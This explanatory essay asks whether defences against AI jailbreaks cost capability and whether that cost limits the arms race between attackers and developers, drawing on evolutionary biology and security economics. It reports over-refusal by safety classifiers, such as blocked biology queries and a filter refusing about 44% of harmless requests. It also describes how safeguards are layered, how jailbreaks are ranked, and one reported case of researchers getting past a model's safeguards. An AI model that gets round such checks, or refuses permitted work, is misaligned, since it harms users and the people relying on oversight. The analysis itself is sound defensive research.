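# Do defences against jailbreaks cost capability, and does that cost limit the arms race?

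## What a jailbreak defence can cost, and what would count as a limit

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Most of the models concerned are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some of what they learn from vast amounts of text could help a person break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. Developers try to withhold that help while keeping the model useful for everything else. Attackers look for wordings that get the help anyway, and so do researchers who hope to find the weaknesses first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than a hundred experts, describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers keep updating their models against newly discovered weaknesses and adversaries keep searching for new ones.

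Each update aims to improve robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that nobody can maximise accuracy and robustness to attack at the same time, so organisations have to accept trade-offs. If every gain in robustness makes the model less useful in some way, developers may at some point stop trying to increase it, and the arms race may slow or stop. But "trade-off" can refer to several different losses, and the arms race can stop while attackers still have plenty of jailbreaks that work.

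Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, count an attack as successful only if it gets past the safeguards and the answer helps with the original harmful request. The attacker turns a request that the model would refuse into a different prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the original request, ignoring the disguise. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It counts all successes equally, although they differ in what they unlock. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by this difference. A minor jailbreak yields an answer that was very unlikely to do harm, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

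### The layers of defence

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned from text, developers train it further on demonstrations and human ratings so that it answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. The model also learns the raters' errors and biases. In adversarial training, developers construct jailbreaks against their own model and train it to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this requires specific examples of failure, which leaves developers behind anyone who invents a new attack.

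A safety classifier is an AI system separate from the main model, and usually smaller, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Classifiers block some harmless material and miss some harmful material, and a developer can choose which error to make more often. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the "safety margin", so that they miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in the margin, which was probably harmless anyway.

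Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and cuts off the customers responsible. Some misuse is hard to spot this way, and enforcement sometimes affects researchers doing useful safety work. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' data for 30 days to manage malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

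Developers stack these layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, a practice called defence in depth. Attackers still have an advantage because they need only one path through, as Xu and colleagues observe. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 distinct attacks from the research literature but only 63 distinct defences. Those figures measure what researchers have worked on, though, and many of the attacks may no longer work on current models.

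### Four capability costs

A capability cost is any burden a defence places on legitimate use. It can be lower accuracy, over-refusal, extra computation or withheld access, and each affects different people.

If a defence lowers a model's accuracy, the model still answers questions but gets more of them wrong. This affects everyone who uses it, and few of them can tell, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

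Over-refusal is a false positive in which a safeguard refuses or blocks a harmless request. The person asking doesn't get the help they wanted, and notices at once. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are the most likely to be refused or blocked, so over-refusal heavily affects people such as security engineers and medical staff, who ask such questions in their ordinary work.

Some defences need extra computing because they run a classifier alongside the model or make the model process the same prompt several times. The developer first pays for the hardware and electricity, and customers later face higher prices and longer waits. Mia and colleagues note that the overhead can recur at every stage when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by planning, using software tools and checking results.

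Withheld access is a developer's policy decision to close a whole subject to most users, or to reserve a fuller version of the model for people it has vetted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Blocking those queries let programmers use the model sooner, but it left biologists with little help in their own field.

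A study that measures only one of these drawbacks can easily underestimate a defence's total effect. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six openly available models and measured accuracy, over-refusal and computing use together, which earlier work had mostly examined separately. One defence was a perplexity filter, a simple rule that rejects text a language model scores as improbable. On the three models with published accuracy figures, the filter did not change scores on mathematics, health and law questions, but it refused outright 43 to 45% of harmless everyday requests, against 3% or less with no defence. Oddly, the paper still recommends such rules as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants when accuracy and speed matter most.

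Counting only refusals can also understate how much a defence degrades a model. Zhang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that has the model process several altered versions of a prompt, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The defended model refused no more everyday requests outright than the undefended one, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 55%, and delay and energy use rose by more than 400%.

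Tests of this kind can't measure the cost of withheld access, because the tester already has the model. Averages hide it too. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but a biologist could still be blocked on nearly every question. Something a user would experience as a block can also appear in test results as lower accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. When a safeguard stepped in during that test, an older Claude model finished the task.

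The cost of a defence limits a developer only to the extent that the developer bears it. Developers bear some of the cost of over-refusal, because frustrated users can leave for a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, and a successful attack may do most of its damage to people who never used the model. A developer weighing its own losses from over-refusal against its own losses from attacks could defend its model much less than would be best for everyone, or much more if angry customers matter little to it and one public scandal matters a lot.

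### Settling, cycling and escalating

If defences against jailbreaks do reduce a model's capability, the race between developers and attackers can take three courses, which biologists have studied for decades in hosts and parasites. In *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, Buckingham and Ashby (2022) surveyed 219 theoretical papers on coevolution, the process in which two populations adapt to each other in turn.

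A race can settle at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its effort or strategy while the other keeps its own. For a developer, this would be the point where a little more defence does as much harm as good. A race can also cycle, with different defences and attacks rising and falling in turn but no lasting increase. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. For example, a developer might remove a burdensome filter once attackers have abandoned the trick it catches, and then find them using the trick again. Finally, both defence and attack can keep increasing, which biologists call arms race dynamics.

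Escalation of that sort should not last for ever. Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017), in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, give the standard reason: rising costs or the organism's physical limits eventually stop it, after which the race either settles or cycles. This argument doesn't show when escalation will end, and it assumes that the cost of a given level of robustness stays fixed. A developer who finds a way to get the same robustness with less loss of capability can escalate further before reaching the limit.

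The three are hard to tell apart from a short record. Buckingham and Ashby warn that a cycle can look like escalation over a brief period, because an observer may see only the rising half. The earliest attacks in the comparison by Xu and colleagues date from 2023. A few years of steadily stronger defences and attacks would look the same whether the race was going to escalate indefinitely or reverse in 2030.

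Even if the arms race settles, it may settle at a point where some attacks still succeed. In the models of Best and colleagues, each round of evolution begins at an endemic steady state, in which host and parasite numbers stay constant and the infection persists. Suppose, similarly, that one jailbreak attempt in fifty succeeds, and that halving that rate would mean blocking twice as many harmless requests. The developer may reasonably decide to leave the defence as it is. An attacker who makes fifty attempts will then still succeed once on average, and nothing in the equilibrium lowers that rate over time. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust and expects people to keep finding jailbreaks of varying severity.

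Buckingham and Ashby distinguish the stability of an equilibrium from its position, and the same distinction applies to the jailbreak arms race. Stability determines whether the race has a limit, but safety depends on the position, meaning how often attacks succeed once the race has settled and what a successful attack unlocks. Frequency alone is therefore not enough to judge safety, since a thousand minor jailbreaks a day might matter less than one universal jailbreak a year.

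### The comparison with biology

Biologists have measured the cost of defence in living things and watched arms races continue for many generations, which nobody has yet been able to do with AI models. The biological terms correspond to the AI terms as follows.

| In biology | In AI |
|---|---|
| Host | The defended system: a model together with its safeguards |
| Parasite | The attacker |
| Cost of resistance: the growth or reproduction an organism gives up, when no enemy is present, because it carries a defence | Capability cost, which testers measure on harmless requests |
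| Coevolutionary hotspot: a place where two species each drive the other's evolution | A model or subject area in which developers and attackers keep adapting to each other |
| Coldspot: a place where they do not | A model that nobody attacks, or that nobody updates |

Over-refusal resembles a mistake that some birds make when defending their nests. Some species lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many of the hosts have evolved to throw foreign eggs out. *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* describes how hosts sometimes accidentally eject their own eggs or break them in the process. Evolution should therefore favour hosts that make fewer of these errors. A developer tuning a classifier similarly has to block jailbreaks while refusing fewer harmless requests.

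The comparison is loose in at least four ways, most obviously in foresight. Natural selection keeps a mutation if it helps now, whereas developers and attackers can both plan ahead. Developers can prepare for attacks that nobody has tried. In the month before it launched Fable 5, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. A developer can therefore accept a loss of capability before any attacker has forced it, or jump to a design that no series of small, immediately useful steps would have reached.

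Another difference is that a new resistance in the host–parasite models spreads over generations, as its carriers leave more offspring, while a developer's fix can reach every user of a hosted model as soon as the developer switches it on. A published jailbreak spreads about as fast, which is why Anthropic and its partners propose to include "discoverability", how easily someone can obtain the technique, when they score a jailbreak's severity. Millions of people also use the same model, so one working attack works on every copy, whereas a population of hosts usually has more variety.

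The biological prediction that costs end escalation depends on the defender bearing those costs. An animal with a costly resistance has fewer young, and no third party can take that loss for it. Developers can pass much of their loss on to users, so capability costs could build up for a long time before they slow a developer down.

Finally, infection drives hosts to evolve resistance by killing them or leaving them with fewer descendants, but a jailbreak does not kill a model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned less than three weeks later with a new classifier that also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The breach did put pressure on defences, but through the decisions of a company and a government, either of which could have decided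 differently.

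## Mathematical models of costly defence

In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) listed four possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race. One species may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its own optimum and keep the other from reaching one. Both may reach an optimum given what the other is doing, as Dawkins and Krebs thought flowers and bees had done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. They also thought that a race could harm the species running it. They argued that ordinary natural selection can produce a runaway process, which might eventually hasten the extinction of a lineage, in a passage from their conclusion quoted in the blog post *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008).

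Their "life-dinner principle", taken from one of Aesop's fables, concerns which side should be ahead. A rabbit that is too slow dies, while a fox that is too slow only misses a meal. Selection therefore acts more strongly on rabbits, so they may out-evolve foxes. Other differences can reverse this. For instance, foxes are much rarer than rabbits, and a rabbit that never meets a fox gains nothing from the extra muscle it has to feed.

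Both asymmetries exist in jailbreaking. An attacker who fails loses a few minutes, or perhaps an account, whereas a successful attack can force a developer to withdraw a product, so the developer should try harder. But attackers are a small minority of users, and a defence that refuses or delays honest users does so every day, even when nobody is attacking. And if a breach mostly hurts people outside the company, the developer, like the attacker, may have little to lose.

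### Where more defence stops paying

A simple rule from economics is that a little more defence is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. Defence stops rising where its marginal cost, the cost of the next small addition, equals the marginal harm it prevents. Such a point exists only if further defence eventually costs more or prevents less harm.

The rule is easiest to see at work in an example with invented numbers. Suppose a defender chooses a level of defence x, an attacker chooses a level of effort a, and the probability of a breach is

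p = 1/(1 + e^(x − a)).

The probability of a breach, p, is one half when defence effort x equals attack effort a. Each additional unit of x relative to a multiplies the odds against a breach by e, about 2.7. If a breach occurs, the defender loses L and the attacker gains G. Defence costs c·x²/2 and attack costs d·a²/2, so each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The defender minimises L·p + c·x²/2, the attacker maximises G·p − d·a²/2, and each takes the other's effort as given.

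A small increase in effort on either side moves p at the rate p(1 − p), downwards for defence and upwards for attack. The marginal rule then gives one equation for the defender and one for the attacker:

L·p(1 − p) = c·x

G·p(1 − p) = d·a

If L = 8, G = 4 and c = d = 1, dividing one equation by the other shows that the defender's effort, x, is twice the attacker's, a. Substituting that into the formula for p leaves a single equation, whose only solution gives the equilibrium x ≈ 1.68 and a ≈ 0.84. The chance of a breach, p, is still about 30% there.

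| Case | Defence x | Attack effort a | Breach probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Defence costs half as much (c = 0.5) | 2.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Attack costs half as much (d = 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Both cost half as much | 2.65 | 1.33 | 0.21 |
| Defender bears half the harm (L = 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The point where this race stops depends on both sides' costs. Lowering the cost of defence cuts the defender's total burden (expected harm plus the cost of defending) from 3.8 to 2.5, while lowering the cost of attack raises it to 6.0, even though the defender works harder. If a new tool made jailbreaks easier to find, a developer could follow the rule exactly and still suffer more breaches.

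When both sides' costs halve, both put in more effort, but the probability of a breach falls, so rising effort on both sides does not necessarily mean that the arms race is getting out of hand. When only the defender's costs fall, the attacker's effort drops from 0.84 to 0.55, because an attacker who is already likely to fail gains less from each extra unit of effort as the defence improves. An attacker who was likely to succeed would instead respond to a slightly better defence by trying harder.

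The last row applies to a developer who bears only half the harm of a breach. That developer stops at x = 1, and the breach probability rises to 50%.

### Models that never settle

In the example, each side adjusts a single quantity until it would no longer benefit from adjusting it further. In many biological models, hosts and parasites instead have distinct genes, and the populations may cycle around an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

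The gene-for-gene model comes from work on flax and flax rust, a fungus that infects it. A plant with a resistance gene recognises a particular product of the fungus and blocks the infection. A fungus whose product the plant doesn't recognise can still infect it, and plant pathologists call that ability virulence. One fungus could in principle evade every resistance gene, rather like a universal jailbreak. If evading them all had no cost, that fungus would take over completely. In the rival matching-alleles model, a parasite has to match its host's type exactly, so no parasite can infect every host. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) reports that Agrawal and Lively think the two models are probably endpoints of a continuum.

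One gene in a plant and one in a fungus are enough to produce cycles of resistance and virulence. Suppose every plant meets one fungus, and only virulent fungi can infect resistant plants. Infection takes away half of a plant's potential offspring, resistance takes away a tenth, and virulence takes away a fifth of a fungus's. A susceptible plant then loses 50% of its offspring, while a resistant plant loses 10%, or 60% if the fungus is virulent. Resistant plants therefore leave more offspring than susceptible ones as long as fewer than 80% of the fungi are virulent. By similar arithmetic, virulent fungi leave more offspring than other fungi as long as more than 20% of the plants are resistant. When virulence is rare, resistance spreads until virulence becomes an advantage. Virulence then spreads until resistance is no longer worth having, and once resistance has become rare, virulence declines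 and the cycle starts again.

1. At first few plants are resistant and few fungi are virulent. Resistance saves more than it costs, so resistant plants spread.
2. Once more than 20% of the plants are resistant, virulent fungi spread as well. The extra plants they can infect make up for their slower growth.
3. Once more than 80% of the fungi are virulent, resistance costs more than it saves. Susceptible plants leave more offspring, and resistance declines.
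4. Once fewer than 20% of the plants are resistant, virulence no longer pays for itself. Ordinary fungi return, and when they are common enough resistance pays again.

The populations would balance with 20% of plants resistant and 80% of fungi virulent, but they don't converge on that point. Each side adapts to the other's present state, but the other has changed by then. In this simple version the cycles continue indefinitely, although a low, constant rate of mutation in both directions would make them shrink.

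The cycle occurs only if both resistance and virulence have drawbacks. If resistance had none, selection would never favour losing it. If virulence had none, fungi would keep it, and once it was common enough, plants would lose resistance permanently.

Halving the cost of resistance does not help the plants here. Averaged over a full cycle, 20% of them are resistant either way, because the cost of virulence to the fungus determines that share. The average share of virulent fungi rises from 80% to 90%, and the plants still lose 0.5 on average, exactly as much as if none of them were resistant. In the example with one dial each, by contrast, lowering the cost of defence left the defender clearly better off.

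That result assumes that plants always meet the same number of fungi, but in a real field, fewer infections would later mean fewer fungi. Frank (1992), in *Models of plant—pathogen coevolution*, reviewed theory and early data suggesting that continual cycles maintain the variety of resistance and virulence genes in plants and their pathogens. His own model with many genes, in *Coevolutionary genetics of plants and pathogens* (1993), counts against the idea that costs will settle an arms race, because the system's stability depended mainly on demography, such as how fast the pathogen could multiply, and much less on the costs of resistance and virulence.

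Where costs matter, how they combine can matter as much as their size. *Epistatic interactions alter dynamics of multilocus gene-for-gene coevolution* modified a standard gene-for-gene model so that the costs of several genes could combine in different ways. Fluctuations were more likely when each additional gene cost more than the last.

Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, replaced the separate genes with a sliding scale from narrow to wide range. A host that can resist a wider range of parasites has a lower birth rate, and a parasite that can infect a wider range of hosts spreads less well in each. The calculation starts with one type of host and one type of parasite, introduces a mutant with a slightly different range, and tests whether it can spread. Repeating this many times shows how the ranges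 evolve over the long term.

When resistance was very costly, both sides kept their ranges to a minimum. At somewhat lower costs, the ranges settled at an intermediate level, or several types coexisted. At still lower costs, the ranges cycled, and when costs were low enough, both sides escalated to the maximum the model allowed. Larger populations also favoured escalation, because hosts met parasites more often and resistance was worth more. Lopez Pascua and colleagues point out that Sasaki had already found, in a gene-for-gene model from 2000, that rising costs can turn escalation into cycling. Lopez Pascua and colleagues' own experiment with bacteria and viruses fitted the prediction.

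The cycles on the sliding scale arise in much the same way as those between plants and fungi. Resistance and infectivity rise together until the cost of resistance to the host exceeds its benefit. Less resistant hosts then do better, and as resistance falls, so do parasites with a narrower range, because they no longer need a wide one. Then both start to rise again. So a moderate cost of defence can settle an arms race, while a somewhat smaller cost can keep it cycling indefinitely.

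It is doubtful that jailbreaks impose a running cost on attackers. A written jailbreak takes almost no effort to keep, so attackers needn't lose an old one during the years when nobody guards against it. In the model of plants and fungi, the cycle stops when a trick is free to keep. The way round a filter stays in circulation, so the filter becomes a burden with no benefit, and the developer has every reason to drop it for good. Attackers do bear a running cost if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. They would then prefer a plain request whenever one worked, which could bring the cycle back.

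In *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions*, Dieckmann, Law and Marrow (1995) showed that cycles can arise without separate genes on each side. They modelled a predator and its prey whose body sizes evolve by small mutations. Prey do best at an intermediate size when there are no predators, and predators are best at catching prey of a particular size relative to their own. Depending on the parameter values, the predator died out, both sizes settled, or both kept changing in a repeating cycle. The third outcome runs against other biologists' argument that endless evolutionary change would need traits that could grow without limit, which hardly any real trait can. The cycles persisted when the model included chance in births and deaths and allowed individuals of one species to differ in size.

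The cycles appeared only when the predator was efficient enough to push the prey away from the size that otherwise suited it best, but not so efficient that it could thrive without following the prey's changes. The prey also had to evolve fast enough to keep the predator from catching up. When it evolved too slowly, the cycling stopped and both sizes settled. An arms race can therefore stop because the defender adapts too slowly, so its end does not necessarily mean that the defender is doing well.

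### How much a firm should spend on security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, took a narrower problem than the biologists and got a definite number out of it. Their model has a single firm and attackers who don't react to its defences. The firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Without further security an attack succeeds with probability v, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. Spending an amount z lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v). The firm's net benefit is therefore

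[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

This net benefit is greatest where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is the marginal rule again. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss v·L.

The number comes from diminishing returns. In one of the two families, every dollar cuts the remaining breach probability by the same percentage. If the first dollar prevents y dollars of expected loss, the best total spending is ln(y)/y of the expected loss. That share is zero when y is 1, peaks at 1/e when y is about 2.7, and then falls because very effective security needs little spending.

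A firm that spends the optimal amount on security can still be quite exposed. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples from the other family, the expected loss is $400,000 and any attack would succeed. The firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, and an attack would then still succeed half the time. In the family with constant percentage cuts, it can even be sensible to neglect the most vulnerable systems, because each dollar spent on them achieves so little. In their example for a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should invest only if the vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. By the same reasoning, a developer who believed that determined attackers would always get through could decide not to defend against them.

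Several assumptions support the 37% bound:

- The firm decides once, and its spending has no effect on how likely an attack is.
- It can spend any small amount usefully, with no large fixed cost to pay first.
- Each further dollar reduces the breach probability by less than the one before, and enough dollars bring it as close to zero as the firm likes.
- The firm cares only about expected losses, and no loss is catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb explicitly leave out the protection of national and public assets.

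A jailbreak that helped someone grow a dangerous pathogen clearly falls outside the last condition. The model also measures the burden of security entirely in money. Gordon and Loeb mention that information on a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be secure but unusable, but they leave this conflict between security and access out of the calculation. For an AI developer, much of the capability lost to defences comes from this conflict, so z would have to include a price for every harmless request that its AI refuses.

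The bound also fails for some breach functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. They had left this question open, and Willemson settled it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, where he found cases in which the firm should spend almost 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the function, the figure could come arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples build on functions for which a finite sum removes the threat completely. In the extreme cases, each dollar reduces the threat by nearly as much as the one before, so the firm should keep spending until almost no threat is left.

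Later proofs by Baryshnikov and Lelarge showed that the 37% rule holds for a much broader class of functions, the "log-convex" functions, for which the percentage cut from each further dollar never increases. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) describes these proofs.

Ebel and Mitra kept those functions but added an attacker who responds to the defence. The defender moves first and sets the chance s that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s and decides how many attempts to make, at a fixed cost for each. The best level of defence is generally well above that in the one-sided model, because a weak defence now attracts attempts as well as letting them through.

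Suppose, in their equations, that a breach is worth a hundred times the cost of an attempt and that each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The attacker does best by making about 35 attempts, which give a roughly even chance of success. If the defender brings the success rate just below 1%, attempts are no longer worth their cost and a rational attacker gives up. A similar reduction from 20% to 19% would achieve very little. Ebel and Mitra found that the best level of defence can jump abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability changes, and that the defender's best decision is always one of three types.

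Whether a defence can drive attackers away depends on how much each attempt costs them. If attempts are automated and almost free, attackers will give up only when their success rate is tiny. For example, if an attempt costs a millionth of the value of a breach, the success rate must fall below about one in a million. Account bans and limits on the number of requests could therefore help to end an arms race even if they did not make the model itself more robust, because they make further attempts more expensive.

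### What the models can establish

A model can show that something is possible, or that a general claim is false. A single example of a cycle between traits with limits refutes the claim that endless change needs limitless traits, and Willemson's examples refuted a universal 37% rule. Similarly, the gene-for-gene models refute any claim that costly defence must stop an arms race, but they don't show that jailbreaks and safeguards will cycle.

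Predicting where a particular race will stop requires measurements that the equations don't supply. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure determines the probability of an attack or the vulnerability of a system. Willemson goes further and sees no reason to assume that any function in their two families describes any real system. The same objection applies to the formula for p in the two-dial example, which is useful mainly because it keeps the arithmetic short. With a different formula, the smooth shift in the table could become a sudden jump of the kind that Ebel and Mitra found.

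In the model by Lopez Pascua and colleagues, a small error in measuring the costs could lead an observer to predict the wrong kind of outcome, not just the wrong level of defence.

All these models also fix the list of possible moves in advance. A new kind of attack, or a classifier that does the same job with a tenth of the computing, changes the costs or adds a move. Modellers can then solve the equations again with the new values, but they can't use the models to predict when such a change will come. Most of the models treat each side as one well-mixed population. Models of coevolutionary hotspots relax that assumption by letting conditions differ from place to place, and equilibrium results for machine-learning games replace the organisms with a classifier and an adversary. Both still depend on the costs and moves that the modeller chooses.

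Finding out which model fits a real arms race requires measuring the cost of a defence when nobody is attacking, how steeply that cost rises as the defence gets stronger, and the attacker's own costs. Biologists can measure much of this directly by growing resistant and susceptible organisms side by side.

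## Laboratory measurements of what resistance costs organisms

Biologists measure the cost of resistance by comparing organisms that have a defence with organisms that lack it, where no enemy is present. The two groups should otherwise be identical, but this is hard to arrange. A wheat variety that resists rust usually differs from a susceptible one in many other genes, so the resistance may not be what lowers its yield. Anthropic's comparison of coding scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 meets this requirement, because only the safeguards differ.

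Bacteria make the job easier. Researchers take a susceptible strain and a copy of it with one resistance mutation, mix them in equal numbers in a liquid without the antibiotic, and let them grow together, often for a day. A marker such as a difference in colour lets them count each strain at the start and at the end. Relative fitness, w, is then

w = ln(R₁/R₀) / ln(S₁/S₀),

where R₀ and R₁ are the numbers of resistant cells at the start and the end, and S₀ and S₁ are the numbers of susceptible ones. In other words, w is the number of times the resistant strain doubles for each doubling of the susceptible strain. If w is 0.88, the resistant strain doubles 5.28 times while the other doubles six times, and its share of the mixture falls from 50% to about 38%. After sixty doublings its share would be below 1%.

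A quicker method is to grow each strain alone and compare growth rates, but researchers disagree about how well this predicts the result of a competition. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) found no correlation between the two measures across 35 mutations. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) found a fairly strong one across 55 resistant strains.

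### Plants and animals

*The fitness costs to plants of resistance to pathogens* (Burdon and Thrall, 2003) describes a 2003 experiment in which Tian and colleagues used genetic engineering to produce plants that differed in a single resistance gene. They used *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that geneticists often study, and RPM1, a gene that protects it against a bacterial disease. They inserted RPM1 into a susceptible variety, between two short stretches of DNA that allowed them to cut it out again later. This gave them four independent pairs of lines, each with one line that had the gene and one that didn't. They checked that the inserted gene worked normally and had not landed inside another gene. In a field trial, the plants with RPM1 grew smaller shoots and fewer seed pods, and produced on average 9% fewer seeds than those without it.

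A resistance gene can still be worth having. *Hybrid Incompatibility of the Plant Immune System* reports that *Arabidopsis* plants with a similar gene, RPS5, did 9.6 to 32% better than plants without it when both faced a bacterium that the gene detects. If a gene made plants do 9% worse in healthy surroundings and 20% better under attack, it would be a net benefit once about a third of the plants met the disease.

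Earlier evidence was much less clear. In 1996, Bergelson and Purrington surveyed 88 studies of resistance to disease, plant-eating animals and herbicides, and only about half found any sign of a cost. Burdon and Thrall give the average cost as 3.5%. Some of the studies that found no cost may have compared plants too poorly matched to show a small difference. *Direct and ecological costs of resistance to herbivory*, an update of the survey, reports a significant cost of resistance to plant-eating animals in 82% of the studies that controlled for the plants' other genes.

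The measured cost can also depend on which life stage researchers examine. *An examination of fitness costs of glyphosate resistance* describes morning glories bred to resist glyphosate, a common weedkiller. In a field without the weedkiller, they produced 6% fewer seeds than susceptible plants, a difference that could be due to chance and so would not establish a cost on its own. But fewer of their seeds germinated, and the two effects together meant about 19% fewer viable offspring.

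Burdon and Thrall point out that many modern wheat varieties carry four to six genes against stem rust alone, of which one or two at best still work, plus genes against other diseases. If each of ten genes independently cut seed production by 9%, the plant would lose about 61% of its seeds. Even at 3.5% each it would lose 30%, and breeders would surely have noticed. So either most resistance genes reduce seed production less than RPM1 does, or their effects don't simply add up. RPM1 may be unusual, because plants without it lack the whole gene, whereas most resistance genes have variants that differ by much less.

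Carrying many defences still seems to slow plants' growth somewhat. Giolai and Laine, in *A trade-off between investment in molecular defense repertoires and growth in plants*, compared 187 species and found that wild plants with more immune receptors tended to grow more slowly. Species differ in many other ways, though, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Tian and colleagues' matched pairs.

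The cost of resistance is sometimes hard to detect in animals. White, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic Structure Predicts Granulovirus Resistance Without a Detectable Life‐History Trade‐Off*, tested 12 inbred lines of the Indian meal moth, a pest of stored food. The dose of virus that infected half the larvae varied about twofold between lines, but the more resistant lines were not detectably lighter or slower to develop. Earlier researchers had found that resistance slowed development in lines from the same ancestral stock. With 12 lines, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so White and colleagues could easily have missed a modest cost. They also cite experiments in which the trade-off depended strongly on the moths' food.

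*Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna*, a study of water fleas, suggests that costs may play only a limited role in coevolution. It cites other work in which resistant hosts survived or competed better than susceptible ones even without the parasite. One possible explanation is that one part of a complex immune system can make up for a loss in another.

### The price of antibiotic resistance

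Researchers have made far more measurements of antibiotic resistance. A drug doesn't evolve, so these experiments show how much a defence reduces fitness without an arms race. Melnyk and colleagues combined 179 mutations from 24 studies, covering eight species of bacteria and 16 antibiotics. Average relative fitness was 0.88, a reduction of 12%. A few mutations did not detectably reduce fitness, and mutations that protected against trimethoprim had an average relative fitness above 1 even when the drug was absent.

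Vogwill and MacLean used a larger collection of 822 resistant strains from 77 papers. Strains with resistance mutations in their chromosome had an average fitness of 0.79. Bacteria can also acquire resistance on a plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that they pass to one another, and those strains averaged 0.91. Individual studies found reductions in fitness ranging from little or none to more than 50%. Differences in method may explain part of the gap between 0.79 and the 0.88 reported by Melnyk and colleagues, who counted each mutation separately and accepted only competition experiments. Vogwill and MacLean averaged within each paper first and also accepted growth rates.

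Neither average describes a typical case very well. *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations* (2025) compiled 220 measured fitness costs from 82 studies and found that most were fairly small and a few were very large. It also found lower costs for plasmids than for mutations, as did Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade (2023) in *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance* for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Vogwill and MacLean suggest that plasmids have lower costs because evolution has already reduced those costs in previous hosts, while new mutations often damage genes that the cell needs.

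In Melnyk and colleagues' data, mutations that allowed bacteria to withstand higher doses generally reduced fitness more. But the level of resistance explained only 23% of the variation in fitness, so the strength of a defence only roughly predicts how much it reduces fitness.

Vogwill and MacLean also examined 13 papers in which bacteria acquired resistance in steps, and found that two mutations reduced fitness more than one. When researchers had combined mutations in the laboratory, the pair reduced fitness more than the single mutations would predict. This pattern made cycling more likely in the gene-for-gene models. The extra reduction did not appear in the three papers that studied combinations that had evolved in patients. Three papers is a very small sample, but selection in patients could explain the difference if it had already removed the combinations that reduced fitness most.

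### Costs that fall with time

A cost that researchers measure soon after resistance appears may not last. In compensatory evolution, a later mutation elsewhere in the genome reduces the cost while leaving the resistance in place. Resistant cells with such a mutation grow faster than other resistant cells and replace them. Melnyk and colleagues report that this process can begin within a few generations.

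Vogwill and MacLean cite several experiments, including an early one that Bouma and Lenski published in 1988, in which bacteria adapted rapidly to resistance plasmids until carrying them no longer reduced their fitness. The mutations responsible were as likely to be in the bacterium's chromosome as on the plasmid. In some of the later experiments, bacteria with the plasmid became fitter than their plasmid-free ancestors, although some of that gain may have come from adapting to the flask over many generations.

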